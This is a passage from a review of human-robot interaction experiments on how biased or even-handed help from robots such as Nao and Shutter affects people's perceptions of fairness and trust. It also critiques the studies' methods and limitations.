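Chang and colleagues' data are too thin to support their suggestion that people will find a robot that balances efficiency and equity fairer and will prefer it. Overall perceived fairness barely differed between the two robots, and the four people asked which one they would choose next time split evenly. Participants also used the efficient algorithm first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The study didn't measure trust. It is more useful as a warning to designers, because team members found an allocation unfair even though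 it was nearly perfect by a plausible formula.

### Trust after biased help

The most direct evidence about trust comes from an experiment with physical robots, reported in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024). Forty people played Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, helped by shooting aliens on one side of the screen or the other. Participants played three two-minute rounds and earned $1 for each one they won. Nao helped both sides equally in the first round. In each of the other two, it favoured one side for a minute, either early or late in the round. The favoured side was the participant's in half the sessions and Shutter's in the other half.

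The researchers measured performance trust, which concerns how capable and reliable the robot is, and moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity and ethics. Average moral trust was 4.21 after the equal round, 2.55 after the round with early bias, and 2.64 after the round with late bias. Performance trust also differed between the rounds, but the paper seems to have mislabelled the averages, so the size of that difference is unclear.

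People whom Nao favoured reported more performance trust than those it disadvantaged (5.00 compared with 4.38), but not significantly more moral trust. A biased robot may therefore lose moral trust even among the people who benefit, which outcome favourability alone would not easily explain.

Participants marked 41 per cent of the moral questions as not applicable to Nao, compared with 5 per cent of the performance questions. Those who benefited marked about half of the moral questions this way. The moral averages therefore reflect only people who were willing to judge a robot's morals. The equal round also always came first, so trust might have fallen because the novelty wore off or participants tired of the game. The 2020 Tetris experiment avoids this ordering problem because each pair played with only one guarantee.

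Participants also felt closer to Nao when it favored them, and thought the two robots were closer to each other when Nao favored Shutter.

### Testing Fairness Theory

The same experiment tested Fairness Theory, which Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed to explain when people hold somebody accountable for an injustice. According to the theory, people see an event as unfair when they believe that it left them worse off (reduced welfare), that the responsible party could have acted differently (conduct), and that the party's actions broke a moral standard (moral transgression).

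Claure and colleagues asked participants about each component at three points in every round, then checked how well the answers predicted whether participants called Nao unfair. For this check, they used data from the 20 people who had seen Nao favour Shutter.

| Prediction that Nao seems unfair if there is | Unfair judgements it caught | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced welfare | 91% | 86% |
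| An alternative Nao could have chosen | 72% | 81% |
| A moral transgression | 84% | 92% |
| All three | 65% | 98% |

When all three components were present, people nearly always thought Nao was unfair, as the theory predicts. But 35 per cent of the unfair judgements lacked at least one component, which contradicts a strict reading of the theory. Conduct was the weakest predictor, partly because most people thought throughout the game that Nao had other options, so this belief did little to distinguish fair moments from unfair ones. Another possible reason is that people don't regard a robot's options as real choices of its own.

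Moral transgression correlated most strongly with unfairness, at 0.80. However, players rated moral transgression by saying how socially appropriate Nao's decisions were, and a player who has just called Nao unfair is unlikely to call its decisions appropriate. The two ratings may therefore partly measure the same opinion, as in some surveys of employees.

### How judgements change during a game

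*The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. The first appears to reanalyse the same 40 people, so it isn't independent evidence. Participants watched a video of each round and rated Nao's fairness on a five-point scale at the start, middle and end.

| Round | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
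| Bias in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

In the equal round, the ratings stayed roughly stable and averaged 3.35. After early bias, the rating regained only about a third of what it had lost. Claure and colleagues conclude that fairness falls quickly and recovers slowly. That is plausible, but people had only one minute to change their minds, and the final rating was not significantly below the first.

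Participants rated whole rounds about the same after early bias (1.60) as after late bias (1.63). Under fairness heuristic theory, early information counts most, so early bias should have done more damage overall. But this isn't a clean test of the theory, because participants had already seen Nao help both sides equally for a full round and may have formed their first impression then.

Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, offer an explanation for the slow recovery. In their model, a person watches whom the robot helps and estimates the weight it gives to each player, where 0.5 means equal weight. Perceived fairness depends on that estimate and on how confident the person is:

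$$f = 0.5\,(1 - c) + c\,g$$

$c$ is confidence, from 0 to 1. $g$ is 1 when the estimated weight is exactly equal and falls towards 0 as the weight becomes one-sided. At first the person knows nothing, so $f$ is a neutral 0.5. With a confidence of 0.9 and equal weights, $f$ rises to 0.95. With the same confidence and a $g$ of 0.3, $f$ is 0.32.

The estimate changes faster when a robot repeatedly helps one side than when it helps both equally. If the robot chose sides by tossing a coin, the probability of it choosing a particular player six times in a row would be 1 in 64, and the probability of it choosing each player three times would be 20 in 64. Six in a row is more surprising, so a rational observer learns more from it. In the simulation with early bias, the estimate settled near 0.3 and did not return to 0.5 when the robot became even-handed.

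The model reproduces the general shape of the ratings, but Ahmad and Fukuchi tested it only in simulation, with no new participants. Another possible explanation for the slow recovery is that people pay more attention to unfair acts than to fair ones. The model covers fairness but not trust.

The second study by Claure and colleagues provides new evidence from 36 pairs of people who played side by side, each trying to reach 1,350 points for a $2 bonus. Before the game, Shutter announced its policy, which was to help both players equally, help whoever was behind, or favour one player for 50 seconds of every minute. The researchers paused the game after each minute to ask for ratings, so that later events couldn't influence earlier answers.

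Players rated biased policies at 2.87 out of 5 on average and unbiased ones at 3.71. Under biased policies, the rating dropped from 3.17 after the second minute to 2.38 at the end, when players also learned who had won a bonus. That news may have caused much of the drop.

Expectations mattered too. In the final fairness ratings, players who had expected an even-handed robot gave a biased one 2.11 and an unbiased one 3.85. Those who had expected bias gave ratings of 2.66 and 3.43, a smaller difference that was not significant. But the researchers couldn't control what people expected. After an introduction in which the robot favoured them, only 6 per cent of players expected it to do so again. Those who did expect bias may already have been more suspicious people. The study measured only fairness, so it doesn't show whether announcing an unequal policy in advance would also protect trust in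 an employer's robot.

### Comparison with the human evidence

The results point in the same direction as research on supervisors, where perceived fairness and trust correlate at 0.45, but none of these experiments reports the equivalent correlation for robots. The 2023 Tetris experiment allows a rough comparison if closeness to the allocator is used as a proxy for trust. Players given half the blocks rated the distribution about 0.72 standard deviations fairer than players given a tenth. If fairness and trust were linked as strongly as among employees, trust should rise by 0.72 × 0.45, or about 0.32 standard deviations, which matches the observed 0.32 rise in closeness to the allocator.

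This close match is probably partly luck. Receiving 90 per cent of the blocks instead of half raised perceived fairness by only 0.20 standard deviations, which would predict a rise of 0.09 in closeness, but the actual rise was 0.27. People seem to feel closer to an allocator that favours them even if they don't find it much fairer. Trust in a robot may likewise depend on how much the outcome favours the person.

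The 2023 experiment also supports the idea that people infer how fair a procedure is from the share they receive. Players couldn't see how the allocator made its decisions, but those with a tenth of the blocks rated its procedure 0.61 points less fair than those with half. Because the researchers assigned the shares at random, the shares must have caused the difference in ratings.

People often don't know how a robot decides to divide work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a person and a robot shared the work on a Tangram puzzle. When the robot divided the pieces by its own rule, based on task constraints and the distance from hand to object, only 31 per cent of participants could identify those factors, and another 38 per cent said they couldn't understand the rule. One participant still preferred it to giving voice commands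 and trusted the robot's decisions, believing that it was optimising the collaboration.

The experiments differ from real workplaces in ways that could overstate or understate the effect. Most participants were strangers who played for a few minutes and earned a few dollars. If people rely on fairness most when they know little about an allocator, a short game should exaggerate the effect of fairness on trust. But no participant's livelihood depended on Nao, and a worker whose robot keeps giving the good jobs to a colleague has much more to resent. Short games also leave no time for the exchange of favours that Blau thought builds trust.

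Established teams may react differently from pairs of strangers. Nenna, Nannetti and Gamberini (2026) suggest in *Opening Psychosocial Discussions on Multi-Human-Robot Work Teams* that teams that already work well together have more to lose when a robot disrupts their structure. Nurses who have swapped shifts informally for years might distrust a robot that takes over the roster, even if it divides the night shifts equally.

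None of these papers cites a meta-analysis of experiments with robot allocators, and pooling the existing experiments would be difficult because they measured different outcomes. Two measured trust in the robot, but with different questions, and two measured how teammates felt about each other. The rest measured only fairness, mostly with one or two questions the researchers wrote themselves. A useful next experiment would run for several weeks in real teams and measure trust in the robot and trust in teammates separately.
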